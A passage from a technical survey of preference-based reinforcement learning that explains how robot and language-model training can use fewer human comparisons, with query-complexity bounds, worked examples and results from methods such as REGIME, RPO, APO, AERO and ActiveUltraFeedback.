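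Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR succeeded 89% of the time and RL-VLM-F 65%. This comparison is weaker evidence about query selection, because SPEAR also starts with a rough reward function written by the vision-language model and adds periods of random exploration. In one test, these two additions raised final success from about 25% to 88%.

Replacing people with a model saves wages and attention, but it doesn't necessarily save time. The models in the drawer experiment took about 30 seconds per query, while contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. Wu and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to open a drawer, using 720 comparisons. At four seconds each, a person could have answered them in 48 minutes. Training took 18,200 steps in episodes of 50, and someone had to reset the drawer by hand between episodes, about 360 times, so answering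 questions may be a small part of the human work in training a physical robot.

A model can also answer larger questions than most people would want to. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model rank three to five images at once, which gives three to ten pairwise comparisons per query. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. If three images score 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking them in that order is

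[exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(1))] · [exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1))] = 0.67 · 0.73 = 0.49.

The images were a random sample from the replay buffer. The best version still reached an average success rate of 86% and matched an agent with a perfect teacher at opening a drawer. Careful selection may matter less when each answer takes little effort and covers several images.

These experiments don't show whether the savings would hold with human labellers. SPEAR used none, and a network that predicts when a vision-language model will decline to answer may be a poor guide to when a person will hesitate. The models can also be biased. Wu and colleagues found that, with a simpler prompt, the model's choice could depend on the order of the images. Collecting more answers would not average out this kind of bias, but having the model describe each image separately before comparing them greatly reduced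 it.

The vision-language model also needs the goal described in words, and some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. A model prompted only to prefer faster walking might have favoured the one-legged gait that people corrected in the PEBBLE experiments.

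## How many queries does the theory say are needed?

Researchers have run too few experiments with real people to predict how many answers a new task will need. Theorists instead assume that the reward has a simple form and that people's mistakes follow a known formula, then prove how many answers are enough. These numbers are far too large to plan around, but the proofs show what the required number depends on and how some ways of choosing questions can fail.

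### Regret, query complexity and linear rewards

An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best possible policy. If that policy earns 10 per episode and the agent's first three policies earn 4, 7 and 9, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Many proofs show that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. At that rate, a regret of 10 after 100 episodes would become 100 after 10,000, and the average loss per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

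Query complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs before its final policy is within a chosen margin ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is a better measure than regret for a robot that trains in simulation, because only the final policy matters there. Regret matters when a robot does useful work while it learns.

Most proofs also assume a linear reward, the same kind of weighted sum that Akrour and colleagues used:

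R(A) = w · φ(A).

Here φ(A) lists d known features of trajectory A, such as the distance covered and the energy used, and w contains the person's unknown weights. If x = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between two trajectories, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w · x)].

Learning the reward now means finding d numbers. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every trajectory's return, but *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that such a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

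An upper bound such as d²/ε² covers every problem that fits the assumptions, including the hardest, so a typical task may need far fewer answers. Doubling the number of features d quadruples this bound, and so does halving the margin ε. Theorists usually leave out constant factors and logarithms, so a bound is more useful for seeing how the number of answers grows than for estimating how many to collect. Proving that fewer answers would not be enough requires a separate result, called a lower bound.

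### A design with two features

Suppose a walking robot's reward depends on speed and smoothness, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. Three queries each compare clips that differ by one unit of speed and are equally smooth, so the feature difference is always x = (1, 0). The probability of each answer is the same whether w₂ is 5 or −5, so even a hundred such queries wouldn't help estimate w₂.

The information matrix is the sum of x·xᵀ over all the queries. For these three, its rows are (3, 0) and (0, 0). The determinant is 3 · 0 = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. The inverse measures the uncertainty about the weights, and here the uncertainty about w₂ has no limit. A fourth query with x = (0, 1) changes the second row to (0, 1). The determinant is now 3, and the inverse has 1/3 and 1 on its diagonal, so the variance of the estimate is three times as large for w₂ as for w₁.

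Optimal experimental design chooses questions to optimise a property of this matrix. The most common version, D-optimal design, maximises the determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. With four questions, asking two about each feature gives a determinant of 4, compared with 3 for the uneven split. In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the D-optimal proportions also minimise the largest uncertainty about any candidate comparison.

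This simple matrix doesn't depend on the answers, so a system can plan a batch of questions before collecting any. It also discourages near-duplicate questions, because each repeat adds less to the determinant than a question about a neglected feature. The covariance matrix in Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF plays the role of this matrix's inverse.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to policies. Their procedure, REGIME, finishes all its exploration before a person answers anything:

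1. Explore without a reward until a learned model predicts accurately where actions lead.
2. Use the model to predict the average features φ(π) of every policy. Pick the two policies whose difference the earlier pairs cover least, add it to the information matrix, and repeat N times.
3. Run both policies in each pair once and record the trajectories.
4. Ask a person to compare all N pairs.
5. Fit the weights to the answers and output the policy with the highest predicted reward.

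Step 2 maximises √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is a difference and Σ is the information matrix. After the three speed questions, this score is largest for two policies that differ in smoothness. Σ starts with a small positive number on its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

In a small environment with S states and A actions, Zhan and colleagues' bounds, without constants and several other factors, are

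human answers: κ²d² / ε²,

trajectory pairs: (S²·A·d + κ²d²) / ε².

The factor κ depends on the range of the rewards. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) requests a human answer for every pair it collects, so the larger expression applies to both counts. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features and κ = 5.1, the bound on human answers is about 155 times smaller for REGIME. With REGIME, the person doesn't have to answer questions while the agent learns how the environment works, but the agent still needs the same amount of practice.

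In the 2017 experiments, collecting all the labels at the start badly hurt the Atari agents, and the early Pong clips showed little scoring. REGIME also asks all its questions at once, but it should avoid this problem because it chooses policies that differ in every way the available policies can differ. If any available policy can score, the questions should include scoring. Zhan and colleagues cite PEBBLE as a practical example of their framework, but the theorem doesn't explain PEBBLE's results, because PEBBLE's exploration phase spreads out the visited states without checking which features the comparisons cover, and PEBBLE keeps asking questions throughout training.

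An offline agent is limited to the coverage of its recorded data. The algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* handles this limit with pessimism, which means it lowers its estimate of a policy's value where the data leave that value uncertain.

### The price of one-sided answers

If one trajectory is so much better than another that everyone prefers it, the answers show that the gap is large but not how large. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve measures this. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the first trajectory, and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope that can occur:

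κ = 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g),

where g is the largest possible gap in total reward.

| Largest gap g | Preference for the better trajectory | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Because the bound contains κ², a maximum gap of 10 multiplies it by almost 500 million. This is a worst case, and a system can avoid much of the problem by comparing trajectories of similar quality. Close pairs gave little information in the earlier calculation because the only unknown was which clip was better. The aim here is to measure the size of the gap, which can't be done with pairs so far apart that the answer is always the same.

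Even for a small gap of g = 1, with ten features and a margin of 0.1, κ²d²/ε² is about 259,000 answers, or 288 hours at four seconds each. By comparison, PEBBLE needed 1,400 queries on Walker, where it had to train a neural network. The full bound also contains the fifth power of the episode length, if the limits on the features and weights stay fixed.

Zhan and colleagues reduce κ by having the person compare two actions in the same state, judging how well things would go if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. If one bad action can lower the total reward by at most 2 out of a possible 10, κ falls from 22,000 to 9.5. But the person has to foresee the best possible continuation of each action, which may be much harder than comparing two finished clips.

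### Sampling a reward instead of searching for the best case

Step 2 of REGIME is easy to write down and very hard to carry out. Optimistic algorithms, which act as if the uncertain reward were as high as the evidence allows, have the same difficulty. In each round they look for the policy that maximises

predicted return + β · √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where x is the difference in average features between this policy and a comparison policy, V is the information matrix so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. RUNE's bonus belongs to single steps, so an ordinary learning algorithm can add it up along a trajectory. The bonus in this formula depends on the average behaviour of the whole policy and doesn't split into rewards for single steps. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor showed in 2021 that such problems are intractable even in small environments whose rules the agent knows. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference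 Optimization* (2025) likewise calls an earlier optimistic algorithm for trajectory preferences computationally infeasible.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search with a random draw. Each round of their method, RPO, fits the weights ŵ to the answers so far and then samples

w̃ ~ Normal(ŵ, β²V⁻¹).

Each sampled w̃ defines an ordinary step-by-step reward, so a standard learning algorithm can find a good policy for it without a special planner. The person then compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. In the two-feature example, after three questions about speed and one about smoothness, the sampled weight for smoothness varies about 1.7 times as much as the one for speed. So in some rounds the agent trains as if smoothness mattered a great deal, and the person judges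 a very smooth walk.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most of order √(κd³T). A second version draws the weights around zero instead of ŵ. Because it ignores the person's preferences while exploring, it can perform badly throughout training, but its final policy comes within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare RPO's bound with REGIME's bound on trajectories. REGIME's bound on human answers, κ²d²/ε², is the fairer comparison for human effort. If κ has the same value in both, RPO's bound is lower only when the number of features, d, is less than κ. With 10 features and κ = 5.1, RPO's bound is about twice as high as REGIME's. RPO's clearer advantage is that it is computationally tractable.

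### Choosing from a batch

RPO still waits for an answer in every round. The improved version, LRPO-OD, collects trajectory pairs until the determinant of the information matrix would grow by a set factor if the person judged them all. It then chooses which pairs to ask about one at a time, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have if the person had judged every pair in the batch once.

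Suppose a batch has ten pairs, nine that vary only speed and one that varies only smoothness, and the matrix starts with 1 in both diagonal positions. Asking about all ten gives a determinant of (1 + 9) · (1 + 1) = 20. Asking four questions about speed and three about smoothness gives the same determinant, (1 + 4) · (1 + 3) = 20, with three fewer answers. But the batch has only one smoothness pair, so the person would have to judge it three times. In the calculation, these count as three independent answers, although someone who remembers the pair will probably repeat the first one.

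Choosing queries greedily reaches at least 63% of the best possible logarithm of the determinant. The guarantee is weaker for the determinant itself. If the best determinant were 1,000, the greedy choice could reach only about 79. Still, the bound on regret grows only by a constant factor, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of T. Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

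The theory doesn't guarantee a saving in the total number of queries. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, Sekhari and colleagues proved that on some problems, keeping regret to the order of √T over T rounds requires a number of queries proportional to T. Easier problems need far fewer. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm for choosing single actions that can stop asking once the best action is clear. It needs on the order of d²/Δ² queries, or T if that is smaller, where d measures how complex the set of possible reward functions is and Δ is the smallest margin by which people prefer the best action to any other. With d = 10, d²/Δ² is 625 for a margin of 0.4 and 62,500 for a margin of 0.04.

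### A test on balancing a pole

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO on a simulated cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A program compared pairs of trajectories using the task's real reward. Each of the 30 rounds produced five pairs, so each run could use at most 150 comparisons. Over ten runs, RPO and both of its batch versions performed about as well as PPO trained on the real reward, and the version with optimal design needed the fewest comparisons.

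The PPO baseline used 4.9 million real reward values (24 · 4,096 · 50), but the preference-based agents did not necessarily train less. They ran 30 PPO steps in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in all. If the 50 in the baseline's figure counts its PPO steps, the preference-based agents trained about 18 times as much. That much training takes little time on a fast simulator, where a complete run took under three minutes. The task is also one of the easiest in robot control, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list harder tasks and real human feedback as future work.

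### How random prompts can miss something

Choosing questions at random can fail badly when one important feature rarely appears. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a two-feature example. In the paper's setting, which resembles language model training, the learner chooses a prompt, a person compares two responses to it, and the learner must end up with a good response to every prompt.

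There are N prompts, each with the same two possible responses. For all but one prompt, the responses differ by x = (1, 0). For the exceptional prompt, they differ by x = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are

w = α · (1/2, √3/2),

so the first response is better by α/2 everywhere. Das and colleagues set α = 2 · log(N − 1), which makes the person choose the better response with probability 1 − 1/N.

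With 10,000 prompts and a budget of 100 random questions, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never sees the exceptional prompt and every answer favours the first response. Among weight vectors no longer than the true one, (α, 0) fits these answers best. With these weights, the learner chooses correctly for the other 9,999 prompts. For the exceptional one, it predicts a gap of −α/2, so it picks the wrong response and loses α/2, or about 9.2.

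Two well-chosen questions would be enough. If both answers favour the first response, the answer about an ordinary prompt pulls the estimated weights towards (1, 0), and the answer about the exceptional prompt pulls them towards (−1/2, √3/2). The best fit then lies exactly halfway between these directions, where the true weights are. A design based on the information matrix would select the exceptional prompt quickly, because the weight on its second feature would still be uncertain after the first answer.

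The result doesn't show that random sampling fails in general. The loss of 9.2 is for the worst prompt, and the average over all prompts is only 0.0009. The result also requires a budget far below the number of prompts. With 30,000 random questions instead of 100, the chance of missing the exceptional prompt would be about 5%. The gap is so large partly because α grows with N. The example matters most when a rare prompt has serious consequences, such as a medical emergency.

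Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty under the information matrix. Its loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and simulated preferences for positive film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen by APO, predicted preferences better than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Responses from the APO-trained model won 60% of comparisons. They also won 60% in a second test, which used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and dialogue data. More than half of the training pairs in the second test were near-ties, a mixture on which Das and colleagues expected random sampling to do badly.

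### Uncertain about the size or about the winner?

An information matrix can also keep asking about preferences that are already settled. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is clear. The second range includes zero. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore score a question by

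width of the uncertainty − |estimated gap|.

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so their rule selects the second. They prove that this rule can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose d pairs each test a separate feature, and the gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is ε. A rule based on the matrix alone needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

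Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair correctly, including near-ties, but choosing the wrong one of two almost equal responses has very little effect on the agent's performance. They leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

### How well do the assumptions fit?

A linear reward is reasonable only if the features already describe what the person cares about. In the PEBBLE demonstration, people taught a robot to walk on both legs instead of one. If the features had recorded only speed and height, no choice of weights could have expressed that preference, however many answers the people gave. A deep reward model avoids this by learning its own features, but the proofs for fixed features no longer apply. As a compromise, Das and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pre-trained language model and using the answers to learn only the weights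 of a new last layer. The forward-backward method of Yang and colleagues similarly fits the assumption of a linear reward on fixed features, at least until it fine-tunes them.

Assuming that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model is another idealisation. The model allows for random mistakes, which average out, but not for the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* who consistently preferred some clips with lower rewards. More such answers would make the system more certain of a reward that differs from the formula, which is good if the people are right but bad if they have misunderstood the task. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the form of the preference model also affects how well comparisons identify the reward. It cites work by Knox and colleagues in which answers identify the reward better when people judge a clip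 by how far its actions fall short of the best ones than when they judge it by summed reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes other assumptions by allowing rewards that depend on the whole history of an episode and answers from several imperfect sources.

Some savings disappear when answers are unreliable. Sorting 16 responses takes on the order of 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. But *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that sorting requires immediate, reliable answers that never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

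The proofs also assume that the agent can plan almost perfectly. RPO needs an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a nearly optimal policy for any sampled reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use PPO, which has no such guarantee on complex tasks. If PPO gets stuck on a poor policy while training on a reward for smoothness, the person never sees a smooth walk, and the sampled reward produces no useful question.

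### Ideas that have reached working systems

Practice sometimes came before theory. PEBBLE explored before its first query and sent queries in batches two years before REGIME, and Zhan and colleagues designed their framework to resemble PEBBLE. In robot learning, optimism appears mainly as rough approximations without the guarantee, such as RUNE's bonus for single steps. Sampling a complete reward function and training a policy for it is practical when simulation is fast, as in the pole-balancing test, but much less so for a robot arm that needs a million steps to train each new policy.

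Optimal design has advanced most in settings where the system can choose freely from a list of prompts and responses. A robot must learn how to reach a situation before anyone can judge it, but a language model can answer any prompt immediately, so the system only has to score the candidates on the list. This is why APO could run on real, though small, language models. Ji and colleagues prove further bounds for this setting, as does "Exploratory Preference Optimization".

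## How do language models choose and explore the responses people compare?

A language model can write twenty responses to the same prompt in a few seconds, and a person then compares two of them. The system has to choose which prompts are worth the person's time and which two responses to show. It also needs a way to produce good responses that the model would rarely write.

Researchers often treat choosing which responses to compare as a contextual dueling bandit, a problem Dudík and colleagues described in 2015. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that choice. Here the prompt is the context and the possible responses are the options. The learner picks two responses and finds out only which one won. Its choice doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so it doesn't have to learn how its choices change an environment.

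Exploration is still necessary because a selection rule can only pick from responses the model has written. If the best response to a prompt has a 0.1% chance of appearing each time the model answers, twenty answers have only about a 2% chance of including it.

### Training directly on comparisons

Many of these systems use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

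Ordinary training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is usually the language model as it was before preference training. For a reward r, prompt x and response y, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

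The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one one-twentieth as likely. Their implied rewards are 0.3 and −0.3, so the policy assigns this preference a probability of 65%. More training on the pair would widen the gap between the two rewards.

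DPO can learn from a fixed dataset, while online DPO collects comparisons of responses written by the current model. Systems that choose which comparisons to collect often also train a small reward model to estimate uncertainty.

### Asking only when the model is unsure

Ji and colleagues proposed reducing the number of human comparisons by asking for one only when the system can't yet predict which response is better. Their theoretical algorithm needs on the order of d²/Δ² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest margin between the best response and the others. Its regret is on the order of d²/Δ. Neither bound grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

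Their practical version uses the gap between the two implied DPO rewards as a measure of confidence. If the gap is large, the system accepts its own prediction as the label. In their experiments, this method matched ordinary DPO with about half the queries. ActiveDPO, a related method, also uses the language model itself as the reward model when selecting data.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use a group of reward models to make this decision. For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 responses. A shared text encoder with 20 small networks on top then scores them, and each network votes for its favourite. The system measures the split with the vote entropy,

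−Σ p_j · log p_j,

where p_j is the share of votes for response j and the logarithm is natural. A unanimous vote scores 0 and a 10–10 split scores 0.69. The median prompt scored about 0.41 in one run, close to a split of 17 to 3.

The system sorts each batch of 128 prompts into high and low disagreement with Otsu's method, a technique from image processing. It tries every dividing line and chooses the one that maximises

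w₀ · w₁ · (u₀ − u₁)²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts on each side and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, a split in the middle gives 0.12 and any other split gives 0.05. The threshold adapts to each batch, but some prompts always land in the high group, even if the networks disagree very little about any of them.

For prompts with high disagreement, the system asks the labeler to compare two responses. One of the 20 networks, chosen at random, picks the first response, and the second is the one whose reward gap to the first varies most between networks. For the other prompts, the system takes the pair whose winner it can predict most confidently and uses that prediction as the label. It also drops pairs for which most of the networks predict a nearly even chance of either response winning. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but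 the reward networks train only on the labeler's answers, so their own predictions can't reinforce their mistakes in the way SURF's pseudo-labels can.

Singhal and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions, and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, to answer all the queries. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each response with a fixed reference answer and applies a correction that reduces the advantage of long responses. SEA, the closest earlier method, also mixes real and synthetic labels but doesn't use disagreement to choose which prompts get real ones. The table gives win rates, with the number of real queries in brackets.

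| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30 to 40% fewer queries than SEA, and its win rate was no lower. Only the Qwen result also shows a clear improvement in quality. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of 500 prompts judged by GPT-4.1, the final 8-billion-parameter models performed almost identically. After a correction for length and formatting, AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the untrained starting model 17.0%.

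To test whether disagreement was a useful signal, a control experiment sent the judge the same proportion of prompts as AERO did, but chose them at random. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every query budget that could be compared. This is good evidence for choosing prompts by disagreement, but the threshold matters less. In single runs, always asking about the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 queries, while AERO reached 63.8 to 64.6% with about 27,000. The same reward model answered the queries and judged these win rates, so the advantage may not carry over to another judge.

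Over three runs, AERO needed 110,000 fewer queries than online DPO, but it used about 160 hours of GPU time instead of 67 because it generated ten times as many responses. At a minute per comparison, people would have needed more than 1,800 hours to answer the additional queries. Avoiding those queries saves much less time if a reward model makes the comparisons.

### Which two responses to show

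*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) requests one comparison per prompt and tests different rules for choosing which two responses to compare. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt. Twenty small reward networks together estimate a reward for each response and a range around it. After each batch of 64 prompts, the system trains the networks on the new labels.

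Suppose four of the responses have these estimates:

| Response | Estimated reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

InfoMax chooses the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, which here is B and C. The gap between them could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5, so the chance that B wins could be from 52% to 92%, the widest interval of any pair.

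Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from its range and selects the response with the highest draw, then redraws until a different response comes out highest. Only A and B can come out highest here, so it always compares those two. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B. It chooses the response with the best worst-case result, then the opponent that produces that worst case. Both rules come from problems in which the learner loses something whenever it picks a poor option.

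Melikidze and colleagues add two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the winner of one random draw with the loser of another. In the example, it compares A with D about seven times in eight and B with D otherwise. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest reward gap that the ranges allow. In the example, that pair is A and D, whose rewards could differ by as much as 4.7.

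The main experiment used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the language model Qwen 3 235B judged the responses. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. They tested the language models on school mathematics, instruction following, avoiding common falsehoods and AlpacaEval 2. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a model recognises better responses. The table shows the gain over the starting model, with 0.01 equal to one percentage point.

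| Rule | Pair in the example | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | B and C | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | usually A and D | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random choice when used with DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also produced worse reward models than random choice. InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random choice in reward modelling, just short of the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant.

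DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better with DPO. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they beat random choice and the three older rules, which used 60,000. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, which relies on a model judge, but DRTS also beat random choice on the other three tests, by about 4.7 percentage points on average. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the original UltraFeedback pairs.

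The advantage in reward modelling is less certain. Over five repeated runs, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the single result for random choice. The higher figures in the table come from settings tuned separately for reward modelling, which may explain the difference. The researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule, while random choice has none to tune. With DPO, the repeated runs still averaged +0.114 and +0.101, more than twice the result for random choice.

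Random choice also did much better when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other methods for training directly on comparisons, but only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best and reached their top performance with far fewer comparisons.

The count of comparisons also excludes some earlier supervision. The selection networks take their inputs from an existing reward model, so the system had learned a great deal about good responses before its first query. This is reasonable when a suitable reward model is available, but the method may not save as many comparisons in a specialist field without one.

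### Why a large difference can be more useful

With a reward gap of 4, A should beat D about 98% of the time, so the answer can provide at most 0.13 bits of information. The limit for B and C is about 0.75 bits. Selecting pairs by information gain would normally mean choosing B and C, yet choosing pairs like A and D led to a much better language model.

The reason is probably that DPO trains the model directly on both responses in a pair, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. If both are excellent, part of the training makes an excellent response less likely. The model can learn much more from a comparison between a correct explanation and a confused one.

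The judge's average scores, out of 5, show how different the datasets were:

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, but their rejected responses were nearly as good. InfoMax often chose small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict because they sometimes write a good answer but often fail. A large quality gap between the two responses makes the label more reliable.

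Melikidze and colleagues based their two rules on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), which holds that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Geng and colleagues' method never queries a judge. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and labels the larger model's response as better. In the same experiment, this method had the highest average gain with DPO, +0.137. Its average score gap was 1.6, compared with 2.8 for DRTS, so a wider gap doesn't seem to help beyond some point.

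If the most useful pairs for DPO are the ones whose answers are easiest to predict, a person may not need to judge them. But the reward model trained on Geng and colleagues' pairs gained only 0.100, far less than with random choice. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, and these pairs had little variety because they came from only two language models. The pairs were also much less effective when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO.

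This may also explain why uncertainty helped in AERO but not in ActiveUltraFeedback. AERO uses disagreement to decide which prompts to ask about. For the rest, it picks the pair with the most predictable winner, which usually means a large gap in predicted reward. When it asked about only 15% of prompts, most of its training pairs were these predictable ones, and performance didn't fall. The random-routing test used the same rules for choosing pairs, so disagreement must have helped, but predictable pairs may account for much of AERO's performance.

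### How reliable are the judges?

No people answered queries in the AERO or ActiveUltraFeedback experiments. AERO's judge always picks the higher-scoring response, however small the difference, like the perfect scripted teachers used for robots. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the inconsistency of human answers. AERO's synthetic labels contained many errors. Only 76% of the 6,381 checked agreed with the judge.

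In ActiveUltraFeedback, the judge rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The system averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of taking only the most likely rating. If the judge gives 5 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%, the score is 4.6. This avoids ties between responses that would otherwise both get a 5.

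The resulting scores agreed with the original UltraFeedback preferences on 76.7% of 60,829 pairs. Letting the judge reason before scoring lowered this to 73.5%, because the judge then usually put all the probability on one digit. Agreement with the original labels doesn't establish that a judge matches human preferences, since UltraFeedback's labels also come from AI.

A judge that scores higher on a benchmark can still produce worse labels for training. A specialised reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen judge. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the specialised model to label data in early experiments, the language models trained on that data were significantly worse.

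### Training a model to write less familiar responses

ActiveUltraFeedback gets varied responses from 30 different models. This works well for improving a small model, but a lab training its best model may have no stronger models to sample from. Several methods instead add an exploration bonus to DPO, which makes the model more likely to generate responses it would otherwise rarely produce.

Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation, or XPO, adds one term to the loss. As Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe its implementation, the model minimises

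DPO loss + κ · E[log π(y|x)],

where the average is over responses y written by the reference model and κ sets the strength of the bonus. The new term falls when the policy gives lower probability to responses that the reference model writes often. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely.

Xie and colleagues also proved that if the model explores only through its own randomness, rather than deliberately, the number of samples required can grow exponentially with 1/β. A small β permits large changes from the reference model, so the best policy may depend on responses that the reference model almost never writes.

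Any move away from the reference model lowers the XPO term, so the comparisons have to determine which unfamiliar responses to try. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. For a policy with the same probabilities, the average log π over the reference model's responses is −0.72. Raising C to 10%, with A at 50% and B at 40%, lowers the average to −0.80, which improves the loss. But raising A to 70%, with B at 29.5% and C at 0.5%, also improves the loss, because the average falls to −0.74 even though C becomes rarer.

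### Do the bonuses reward exploration?

Some earlier work justified exploration bonuses by training the reward model to be optimistic. In that formulation, the reward model fits the recorded answers and also tries to raise the best value that any policy could achieve:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss − κ · max[E(r) − β · KL(π, π_ref)].

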